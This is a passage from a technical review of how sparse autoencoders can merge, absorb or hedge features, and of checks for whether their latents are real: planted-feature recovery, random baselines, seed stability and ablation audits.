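The network's weights give a stronger argument against the rotated dictionary. The toy network's output for red depends only on the position of h along the red axis. Moving h from triangle to square doesn't change that output, so it is the same for red triangles and red squares. No output is read along a diagonal, so the rotated dictionary hides how the network uses the activations, even though it describes them equally well.

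A linear probe would not settle the matter. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, notes that a probe can detect "red" even in a network that has only one unit per combination, by adding up the units for all the red shapes. What the next layer can compute is more informative. With one unit per combination, a single neuron can select black circles and white triangles while rejecting black triangles and white circles. This is impossible if colour and shape contribute separately to h, because any linear score s then satisfies

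s(black circle) + s(white triangle) = s(black triangle) + s(white circle)

### Too few active latents, or too many

SAEs can also mix features when training doesn't penalize the sizes of the latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied what happens when L0 differs from the average number of features present, which they call the true L0. They mostly used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs, so L0 doesn't have to be a whole number.

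Their smallest toy model had five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, for a true L0 of 2. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. The researchers then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of the feature correlated with all four. When the correlations were negative, the latents acquired a negative component, and without correlations they acquired none.

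A worked example in their proof shows why the autoencoder joins features that occur together. Suppose that feature f₁ occurs alone in 40% of inputs and together with f₂ in another 40%, both have strength 1, and only one latent may be active per input. A latent along f₁ misses f₂ whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.4. Tilting the latent to 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, rescaled to length 1, reduces the error to 0.154. The proof keeps the second latent fixed along f₂. If the second latent can move too, one latent can point along f₁ and the other along f₁ + f₂, which reduces the error to zero. The best dictionary therefore contains a joint latent even though the loss has no L1 term.

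The proof predicts positive mixing whenever two features occur together in an input with too few active latents, whether or not they are correlated. This doesn't match the clean latents in the uncorrelated experiment or the negative components in the other experiment. The mismatch is probably because the trained SAEs have offsets, which can absorb the average contribution of a missed feature, while the SAE in the proof has none.

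A larger toy model had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18:

- At 5, every latent was affected, and those for common features were the worst.
- At 11, the SAE learned the true features.
- At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features.

The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE that the researchers built from the true features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and here they would reject the SAE with the correct features. The researchers also started training an SAE with an L0 of 2 and later raised it to 11, but many of its latents were still wrong. When they instead lowered the L0 from 20 to 11, the SAE learned the right features.

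To choose L0 without knowing the features, the researchers propose training SAEs at several values and comparing the average absolute cosine between decoder directions:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

If two latents for perpendicular features each take on a share γ of a third feature, the cosine between them rises from 0 to γ². In the toy model with 50 features, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, c_dec rose sharply when L0 fell below roughly 200, and classifiers that used only a few latents worked best near that point. Most of the public SAEs the researchers examined had an L0 below 100. They recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out L0 values that are too low, because c_dec can stay near its minimum over a wide range of L0.

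A low c_dec doesn't guarantee separate features. In the plane that Anders and colleagues studied, the four axis latents and the four diagonal latents both have a c_dec of ⅓. Each image of a coloured shape has one colour and one shape, so the true L0 is 2, and an SAE with k = 1 has to use combinations to reconstruct both. An SAE with k = 2 doesn't need combinations, but without a penalty it can still learn them if it has enough latents for every pair.

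With harder data, training may find neither the planted features nor their combinations, whichever dictionary has the lower calculated loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and trained ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty. Some features occurred only alongside a particular partner. In a two-feature model, theory predicts joint latents for this pattern. But none of the 200 main runs or 3,300 faster runs produced a latent that met the definition of a merged pair, and none recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but even at the best of the five penalty weights tested in the main runs, about 115 latents were active on inputs that contained an average of six planted features. Doubling the training time at that weight changed almost nothing.

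### Checking a latent on new combinations

Presenting each feature alone and then both together can reveal a joint latent. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) did this with planted features in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They recorded which latents each feature activated alone, then compared the union of those two sets with the set of latents the pair activated. Their score is the number of latents in both the union and the pair's set, divided by the number in either, so 1 means the two match exactly.

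In Bolik and colleagues' small toy models, the average score was mostly between 0.8 and 1. This average can hide a joint latent. The SAE in *Broken Latents* would score 0 on the pair it combined, but its average would still be 0.83 if the other five pairs scored 1, so it is better to look at each pair separately. Bolik and colleagues also warn that very narrow SAEs can score well because many inputs activate the same few latents. The test is unsuitable for TopK SAEs, where every newly active latent forces another to switch off.

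If the model is a classifier, we can also test its output. Suppose the inputs that activate a latent most strongly are all red triangles, and the classifier gives them a high score for class 1. We then show the classifier red squares, preferably when neither it nor the SAE was trained on that combination.

| Latent on red squares | Score for class 1 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| active | stays high | the latent and the classifier both respond to red |
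| silent | stays high | the classifier responds to red, but the latent requires a triangle too |
| active | falls | the classifier also uses shape, which this latent misses |
| silent | falls | both depend on the triangle, with or without the colour |

We can then use blue triangles to test whether the colour matters. If it does, the layer may store the combination as a unit, or the next layer may compute it from separate features. If colour and shape contribute separately to the activation h, changing red to blue should shift h by the same vector for triangles as for squares.

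Ablating the joint latent only on red triangles would miss the second case in the table. The latent contributes √2·(r + t)/√2 = r + t to the activation, so removing it removes all of the red along with the triangle. The score for class 1 would fall, and the classifier would seem to depend on a "red triangle" feature even if it used only the colour.

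## Nested features: when a general feature skips some of its cases

A joint latent for "red triangle" takes up extra room in the dictionary, because red things and triangles also occur separately and need their own latents. Nested features don't require this extra room. Every dog is an animal, so a network that represents both properties has "dog" (the child feature) active only together with "animal" (the parent). The pair produces only two kinds of input, dogs and other animals, so an SAE can cover both with two latents, using only one at a time. One latent stands for animals other than dogs, and the other stands for dogs and includes the animal direction as well. The latent that seems to mean "animal" is therefore inactive on every dog, which is called feature absorption.

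### Four planted features

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and reproduced it with planted features. They represented four features, f₀ to f₃, as perpendicular directions of length 1 in 50 dimensions, and built each artificial activation by adding the directions of the features present. Feature f₀ was present in 25% of activations and each of the others in 5%, always at strength 1. They trained an ordinary SAE on 100 million of these activations, using four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent per feature, and each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction matched its feature.

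The researchers then changed one thing. Feature 1 still occurred in 5% of activations, but only when feature 0 was present too. The latents for features 2 and 3 stayed correct, while the other two took this form:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Active when | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | f₀ − f₁ | feature 0 is present without feature 1 | f₀ |
| Child | f₁ | feature 1 is present | f₀ + f₁, rescaled to length 1 |

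When both features are present, the parent's encoder computes 1 − 1 = 0. The child's latent has the value √2 and reconstructs both features by itself.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss. Their proof uses a degree of absorption δ between 0 and 1, with parent encoder weights f₀ − δf₁ and a child decoder direction f₁ + δf₀. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and when both features are present the two latents add up to 2 − δ. This overstates the saving, because the child's decoder direction grows longer than 1 as δ rises. If we hold its length at 1, the sum is

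(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which still falls steadily, from 2 to about 1.41. With the frequencies in the experiment, full absorption lowers the pair's average penalty by about 10%, from 0.30λ to 0.27λ. The reconstruction does not suffer, so even a tiny penalty favours absorption. The penalty weight in the experiment was only 0.00003.

The team repeated the test with superposition, using ten features in nine dimensions, so the directions could no longer all be perpendicular. Each pair had a cosine of about 0.1 or −0.1. Again, the parent's encoder weights excluded the child, and the child's decoder direction contained both features.

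### Varying strengths and imperfect nesting

As with the coloured shapes, when the strengths are fixed, the activations contain no evidence that f₀ + f₁ is a sum. When the strengths vary, absorption becomes partial. Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. With both features at strength 1, the child's latent was 1.27 and the parent's was 0.22. The parent's latent fell to 0.12 at a parent strength of 0.90 and to zero at 0.75.

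These values arise because the child's latent always supplies about 0.78 of the parent direction, which is close to the smallest amount usually present, and the parent's latent adds the rest. An "animal" latent of this kind would be weakly active on most dogs, but a list of its strongest examples would still contain no dogs.

Absorption doesn't require perfect nesting either. In another run, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone otherwise. The parent's latent had the value 1.00 when the parent was alone but only 0.67 when both were present. With a stronger penalty, it was inactive whenever both were present. The child's latent then had the value 1.40 when both were present and 0.70 when the child was alone. When the child was alone, its latent reconstructed about half of the child and half of the absent parent. Absorption therefore adds reconstruction error when nesting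 is imperfect, but only on the few inputs where the child occurs alone.

Absorption can also occur when an SAE limits the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues found it in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 planted features.

### The word "short"

The best-known case in a real network involves spelling. Chanin and colleagues asked the language model Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations, then looked for the SAE latent whose encoder weights best matched each probe. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, the latent for S had an F1 score of 0.81 and seemed to detect words that start with S. But it did not activate on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word.

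A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its value on "short" was about five times the main latent's usual value, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" latent twice, because an ordinary ablation removes everything a joint latent carries. The first ablation affected the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other latent did. For the second, they first removed the S direction from the latent's contribution, and the ablation no longer had a significant effect. So the model used the S direction for "short", even though the S latent did not activate.

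Absorption is the reverse of merging in the dictionary, because it gives separate latents to inputs that share a feature in the network. Suppose a digit classifier represents a plain 7 as μ and a crossed 7 as μ + δ, and its output weights ignore δ. After absorption, the latent for μ is active only on plain sevens. Someone who sees its strongest examples might label it "7" and wrongly expect it to respond to every 7. Someone who tests it on crossed sevens might wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't treat them as sevens.

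Looking at more inputs that activate the latent won't reveal the exception, because the latent is inactive on the inputs it misses. The reconstruction is more informative. In the experiment with four features, the parent's latent drops from 1 to 0 when the child is present, but the component of ĥ along f₀ stays at 1. One can therefore train a probe for the suspected feature and examine the inputs that the probe detects but the latent misses. This requires labels, so someone has to suspect the right feature first.

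Chanin and colleagues built their measure of absorption on the same comparison. They count a case when the probe is correct, none of the main latents for the letter are active, and ablation singles out another latent that is partly aligned with the probe. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents. The measure probably underestimates the problem because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the missing direction.

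### Tied weights and small dictionaries

Tying the encoder's weights to the decoder's, which prevented the combined latent in the previous section, also removed absorption in the toy experiments. This worked even with ten features in nine dimensions, though reconstruction was no longer perfect. But on Gemma-2-2B, tied SAEs still seemed to show absorption. *Broken Latents* investigated whether dictionary size could explain this.

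A tied SAE with eight latents still recovered all four features when one of them was a parent with two children. It failed when latents were scarce, in a test with 20 perpendicular features and only five latents. When the features were independent, the SAE learned the five that contributed most to the squared error. When two of these five became children of a feature outside the group, each child's latent took on some of the parent and a negative amount of the other child, which partly corrects the reconstruction when both children occur together.

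The decoder directions of all five latents were still perpendicular, so comparing them would not have exposed the fault, but histograms of the latents' values did. Each correct latent had one peak, while each mixed latent had four. A mixed latent's value was high when its own feature was present and low when the parent was present without it, and each of these levels split in two depending on whether the other child was present.

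Even an SAE with a single latent can fail to isolate a parent. *Broken Latents* planted a parent in 30% of inputs, with two children that each accompanied it 40% of the time. The latent learned the parent plus some of each child, which lowers the average error, as the tilted latent did in the previous section. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this mixing "hedging" in *Feature Hedging*. They attribute it to the reconstruction loss and find that it gets worse as the dictionary gets smaller. Hedging makes a parent latent respond more strongly when a child is present, whereas absorption makes it respond more weakly or not at all.

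Hedging also limits one proposed remedy for absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. The smallest must reconstruct the activations by itself, which pushes its few latents toward general features. The experiment with a single latent suggests that these latents may also contain some of the children.

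### Children that share the parent's latent

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which one latent for the parent covers all its children and the SAE drops the differences between them. That is merging in the dictionary. In their model, child i has the direction v + αrᵢ. All children share v, rᵢ belongs to child i alone, and all these directions are perpendicular with length 1. If k children are present, the SAE can use one latent for each and reconstruct the activation exactly. With a penalty of λ per active latent, this costs λk. A single latent along v costs λ plus a squared error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

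λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For α = ½, the boundary is at 0.5 with two children present and about 0.31 with five. With only one child present there is no boundary, because the child's own latent incurs the same penalty λ and leaves no error. An image of a single 7 is such a case, since it shows only one variant. So if two kinds of 7 share a latent, a shortage of latents explains this better than the penalty does, as in the crossbar example.

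Zhang and colleagues tested the formula with trained TopK SAEs, using the number of active latents in place of λ. The SAEs switched within one step of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the dictionary kept a latent for the parent and others for what was specific to each child.

### A test with 128 pairs

Most of these experiments involve only a few features. The survey *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the general case as an open problem: when features occur together, under what conditions does every dictionary with the lowest loss contain the true directions, and when does it merge some of them? Levine's research agenda includes a proof that, for one nested pair, the best dictionary has one latent along the parent and one along the joint direction, as in the experiment with four features. The agenda also describes the much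 larger 64-dimensional experiment from the previous section, which Plascencia carried out in part.

Its 256 features have random directions and form 128 pairs. An ordinary feature is present in 1 of 32 activations. In a nested pair, the child can occur only with its parent and is present in 1 of 1,024 activations. Feature strengths vary between 1 and 2. The protocol requires 20 SAEs for each of 165 settings, which differ in the share of nested pairs, the penalty weight and the number of latents. Plascencia's 200 main runs followed the protocol exactly for ten settings, using all 262,144 activations in each training step. The 3,300 faster runs covered all 165 settings but used random batches of 4,096 activations.

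The protocol defines two main outcomes:

- Recovery means that each of the 256 features has its own latent, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between the two directions.
- A merge is a latent within a distance of 0.05 of some combination of two features. The combination must contain at least 0.1 of each feature, and the latent's cosine with either one can be at most 0.90.

Neither outcome occurred in any run, though a third of the faster runs had only 128 latents and so could not have recovered 256 features. The table gives averages for six of the ten settings in the main runs. A feature counts as matched if it has its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

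| Nested pairs | λ | Latents | Features present | Latents active | Median best cosine | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 256 | 8 | 123 | 0.58 | 0% |
| half | 0.001 | 256 | 6 | 78 | 0.57 | 0.1% |
| half | 0.003 | 256 | 6 | 115 | 0.73 | 0.5% |
| half | 0.01 | 256 | 6 | 122 | 0.58 | 0% |
| all | 0.01 | 256 | 4 | 115 | 0.47 | 0% |
| half | 0.001 | 512 | 6 | 120 | 0.71 | 3.6% |

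The reconstruction error was at most about a thousandth of the activations' squared length, but most features had no latent close to them. For comparison, the best of 256 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.34 with a given feature. Doubling the dictionary size helped more than any change in the penalty or the nesting, but still left over 96% of features unmatched.

### Why neither outcome appeared

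The strict definitions may have hidden some merges. A latent can contain unrelated directions with a combined length of up to 0.31 and still match a feature, but the limit for a merge is 0.05. Also, because a parent can be half as strong as its child, the child's latent can contain at most half as much parent as child without harming reconstruction. At that maximum, if the two features are perpendicular, the latent's cosine with the child is 0.89, just under the 0.90 limit for a merge. A slight overlap between the features can push it over that limit.

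But this can't fully explain the result. In the theoretical optimum, each parent still has an accurate latent, so when all pairs were nested, half of the 256 features should have had a match. None did, and on average only 0.2 features per SAE had a latent with a cosine of even 0.90.

The L1 penalty alone is not enough to explain this either. Conjecture's plain L1 autoencoder recovered its planted features, and the SAE in the four-feature experiment had the same kind of penalty. The penalty may have made the results worse at λ = 0.01, where the latents shrank, more of them were active, and fewer features had a close latent than at λ = 0.003. Plascencia did not test other kinds of SAE on these data.

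Denser activity is a more convincing explanation when combined with the overlap between features. In the toy experiment with ten features, fewer than one was present on average, and each added interference of only about 0.1 to the others. Plascencia's random directions have a typical cosine of 1/8. With six features present and a mean squared strength of 7/3, an encoder that measures each feature along its true direction picks up interference with a standard deviation of about

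√(6 × 7/3)/8 ≈ 0.47

Real features start at a strength of 1. With a threshold of 1, the encoder would wrongly report about four absent features per activation and miss about one of the six present. Having many active features does not by itself cause these errors. In the 50-feature experiment described in the previous section, 11 features were present on average, and an SAE with the right L0 still recovered them.

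The features may still be recoverable in principle, as *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) argues for superposition in general. Levine describes a theorem from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. If the directions are known and random, one can exactly recover s active features out of m when the number of dimensions exceeds roughly s·log(m/s). For six out of 256 this is about 23, up to a constant factor, and the experiment had 64 dimensions. But recovery under the theorem requires a separate minimisation for every activation, while an SAE's encoder must find the latents in one step. Levine's proof for nested pairs also assumes the best possible latents for each activation. Plascencia therefore cautions that the missing merges don't show that training failed to reach the lowest loss an SAE with a one-step encoder can reach.

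The experiment also doesn't show that nesting is harmless, because nesting a pair makes its child 32 times rarer. Each child appeared in only about 256 training activations, compared with five million in the experiment with four features. A joint latent for such a rare child reduces the penalty very little, so training may have only weakly favored learning one.

An SAE in this state is of little use for finding which inputs a network treats as the same. With all pairs nested, two randomly chosen activations share about 0.13 planted features on average. But the SAE's latents are active on 45% of inputs on average, so the two activations share an average of at least 50 active latents.

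## Planted features, random networks and interventions: testing whether a feature is real

The SAEs in the experiment with 128 pairs reconstructed their data almost perfectly, although hardly any of their latents matched a planted feature. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a latent corresponds to anything in the network. If a latent is active on several variants of a digit, we can ask four questions before treating it as evidence about the classifier. We can ask whether the same type of SAE finds features that we planted, whether the latent would also appear in a random network, whether it reappears when we retrain the SAE, and whether the network's output depends on it. Researchers have tried all four checks, but mostly on artificial activations and language models, not on tiny classifiers.

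### Recovering 3,200 planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 of these directions, with strengths varying around 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature, and an L0 of 20. The researchers compared TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets any value below it to zero.

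In the simpler setting, every feature was present in 0.625% of activations. In the harder one, frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 300,000, because many latents in real SAEs are also rarely active. The table shows how many planted features had a closely matching latent. For the BatchTopK count, a close match means a cosine similarity above 0.8.

| Type of SAE | Equal frequencies | Unequal frequencies |
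|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7 to 9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7 to 9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7 to 9% |

Reconstruction quality did not reveal these failures. The three autoencoder types that failed in the simpler setting still explained about 67% of the variance. In the harder setting, all four types explained about 71%, although TopK recovered around five times as many features as the others.

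The features that the SAEs recovered in the harder setting were almost all among the most frequent. Given the planted frequencies, if an SAE recovered features strictly in order of frequency, the top 8% would account for 55% of all occurrences, and the top 43% for almost 99%. TopK could therefore miss more than half of the features and still cover almost all occurrences.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on the number of active features for each input allows fewer alternative solutions. The overlap between the 20 random directions produces interference of about 0.5 on each feature, about the same as in the experiment with 128 pairs, where SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered almost nothing. TopK's success shows that recovery is possible despite this much interference.

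For variants of a digit, the bias towards frequent features matters most. Suppose sevens make up 10% of the images and one seven in five has a crossbar, so 2% of images contain a crossbar. In the planted data, the most frequent 8% of features were each present in at least 2.9% of activations, so three of the four SAE types would probably have missed a feature as rare as the crossbar. Both kinds of 7 would then share a latent because crossbars are rare, even though the SAE had enough latents to represent them separately. The exact cut-off depends on the data, but we can test for the bias by retraining the SAE on equal numbers of plain and crossed sevens. If the shared latent then splits, the SAE had merged two kinds of 7 that the network represents differently.

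### SAEs with random directions

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones that could learn very little. They made three such baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

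The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.50. For the editing score, the researchers transferred latents between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" and checked whether only the intended fact changed.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
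|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE's latents were also nearly as easy to describe as the fully trained SAE's. One language model wrote a description of each latent, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate that latent. The predictions were 88% accurate for the soft-frozen SAE and 90% accurate for the fully trained one.

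These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they first appear. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start, so the soft-frozen decoder can still learn quite a lot. When the decoder couldn't move at all, the editing score fell to 0.55. A tighter limit is a better test. At a minimum cosine of 0.95, a direction can reach a cosine of only 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to its start, yet the editing score was still 0.68. Across the models and layers tested, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, often by a small margin.

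TopK's lead on planted features did not show up on the real model, where its frozen versions were about as competitive as those of the other types. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the lead was an artifact of the artificial data. But their main finding is that these scores can't establish whether an SAE has found the true features, so they also can't establish that TopK missed them. TopK was again the best of the four on another set of artificial data with correlated features. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

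A random latent will often respond to two similar inputs. In the crossbar example, the activations of the two sevens have a cosine of 0.98, which is an angle of θ ≈ 0.2 radians. If a latent has random encoder weights and no offset, and is active on one of the sevens, it is active on the other with probability

1 − θ/π ≈ 0.94

Real latents have offsets that make them active less often, which lowers this probability. Even so, a latent that is active on both sevens is weak evidence that anything was learned. For two inputs with perpendicular activations, the probability is only 0.5, and it is much lower when latents are rarely active. Chance is therefore a less likely explanation when a latent is active on two inputs with very different activations.

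### Networks that have learned nothing

One can also randomise the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training and with two versions in which they had replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

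Another language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge where each latent was active. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one, and Bricken and colleagues had found that similar scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. The overlap may therefore be less of a problem in small networks.

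The latents differed more than the scores did. In the random networks, a latent was typically active on only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if they represented more abstract properties. A latent for a single token is easy to describe, so it scores well even in a random network that has learned nothing about that token.

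How can a random network have such latents? Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros. After multiplication by a random matrix W, it becomes

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few are present at the same strengths, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also tested small random networks with ReLU units. The outputs looked sparse even when the inputs were random noise. Random networks may therefore preserve structure in the data, add some of their own, or both. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in language models.

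They argue that a high average score doesn't show that the latents reflect learned computation, because structure in the data or the architecture can also produce a high score. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing learned in trained models.

The same reasoning applies to digits. If two images are at an angle θ to each other, a wide layer of ReLU neurons with random weights gives them activations with a cosine of about

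(sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ)/π

Pairs of images with a cosine similarity of 0.98 stay at 0.98, pairs at 0.5 rise to 0.61, and perpendicular pairs rise to 0.32. Similar images therefore stay closer together than dissimilar ones, so an SAE could learn a latent for sevens before the classifier is trained on any labels.

To check this, one can train SAEs with the same setup on the classifier's activations from before and after it is trained. If the shared latent for the two sevens appears both times, the resemblance between the images is enough to explain it, though the trained classifier may still use the grouping. If a latent groups images that look quite different, and only after training, learning is the more likely explanation.

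### Retraining the SAE from another random start

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the random seed, which determines an SAE's initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

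Two SAEs trained with different random seeds on a layer of Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents shared only 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear and accurate descriptions, so a single SAE misses interpretable latents that another finds. The overlap grew with longer training and shrank with more latents or more active latents per input. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a universal list of the model's features.

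Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent returned. They compared only decoder directions, again with a cutoff of 0.7. A latent returned in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most latents came back nearly every time or almost never, and how many did so depended on the type of SAE:

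| Type of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Latents that return in at least 95% of runs | In at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

The ranking by repeatability is almost the reverse of the ranking by recovery of planted features. TopK SAEs recovered the planted features best but are the least repeatable here, while SAEs with an L1 penalty are the most repeatable but recovered almost nothing in the experiment with 128 pairs. Repeatable latents can also be wrong. In the experiment with coloured shapes, all five SAEs at one setting learned latents for combinations instead of the planted colours and shapes.

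The number of active latents can matter more than the type. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when 64 latents were active per input, about 64% of latents were stable across seeds. That share fell to 56% with 128 active and to almost zero with 256.

Some latents change from run to run because several features share a small space. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 80 features in general directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. Latents for the 80 features returned in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 did so only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found much the same plane each time but divided it differently. The latents for a shape at different angles could behave this way. If individual latents change between runs but together span the same space, they are probably pieces of one feature with several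 dimensions.

Checking whether latents recur across seeds also helps to tell trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had good descriptions. The test only works if the seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose learned that a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 had all used the same seed, and *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the reported stability of archetypal SAEs to a shared starting point.

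A cosine threshold of 0.7 is far too lenient for deciding whether a latent that joins variants has returned in another run. Suppose one run gives all sevens a single latent along μ, and another gives plain and crossed sevens separate latents along μ − δ and μ + δ. The shared latent's cosine with either separate latent is 10/√101 ≈ 0.995, so it would count as having returned even though the second run separated the variants. A better test is to record in each run whether the two kinds of 7 activate the same latents.

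Changing the data is a harder test than changing the seed. Peng and colleagues, in their work on atomic features, trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that any two SAEs shared 26 to 59% of their latents. With principal components, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%. For digits, one could vary how many sevens have a crossbar and check whether the shared latent still appears.

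### Whether the output depends on the latent

A latent can match a planted direction almost perfectly and have no effect when we remove it, as in the toy network that Bal audited. The network had to compress 32 features of unequal importance into eight dimensions, and it dropped all but 22 of them. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on its activations, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13. For each of the 22 features, the audit took the latent with the closest decoder direction and tested it in three steps:

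1. Present inputs that contain only this feature, and compute the latents.
2. Set the chosen latent to zero, rebuild the activation, and pass it through the toy network's output layer.
3. Divide the drop in this feature's output by the average change in the other outputs.

A high ratio means the latent affects its own feature and little else. Bal also tested the reverse, called steering, by switching the latent on when the feature was absent. The table shows the results after Bal removed sources of numerical randomness and retrained both SAEs.

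| | Good SAE (k = 4) | Poor SAE (k = 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a latent at a cosine of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Of these, features that never activate the latent | 2 | 3 |
| Median ratio for ablation | 134 | 68 |
| Median ratio for steering | 38 | 17 |

In the original runs, 17 of the 22 features never activated their closest latent in the poor SAE. Bal describes them as recovered features that failed the causal test, but that SAE had recovered only 11% of the features at a cosine of 0.90, or about two of the 22. Most of the 17 were therefore poor matches. The two failures in the good SAE are more interesting because those features matched their closest latents with cosines above 0.999.

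The toy network stored features 1 and 8 at opposite ends of one axis, with a cosine of −0.9998 between them. The SAE had one latent for that axis. It was active every time feature 1 was present and never when feature 8 was, because a latent can't be negative. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, so it counted the latent as a match for both features. Removing the latent had no effect on feature 8. Pushing the activation in the direction opposite to the latent's raised the output for feature 8 about 310 times as much as it changed the others, so the direction can control feature 8 even though the latent can't detect it.

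This latent doesn't join two features, although its direction alone would suggest that it does. One pass through the encoder is enough to check this by showing which inputs activate the latent. The same caution applies to Bal's small test on GPT-2, where one latent was the closest match for eight of 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The cosines for these matches were only 0.30 to 0.70 in absolute value, and some were negative. Bal leaves open whether the latent has several meanings or the estimated concept directions overlap.

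The audit covered one training run per SAE and presented features one at a time, so its exact counts may not carry over to other cases. Its method also needs a change before we can use it on a latent that joins variants. Suppose the latent has the same value z on a plain and a crossed 7, and the layer feeds directly into the output. Removing the latent then changes the scores by −z·Ud in both cases, whatever the classifier does with the crossbar, so equal effects don't show that it treats the variants alike. To test that, we have to swap the crossbar component δ, which the latent leaves out, between the two sevens and check whether the scores change. The choice of replacement value also matters, since zero ablation gave a misleading result in Casper's digit network.

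### What each type of SAE can separate

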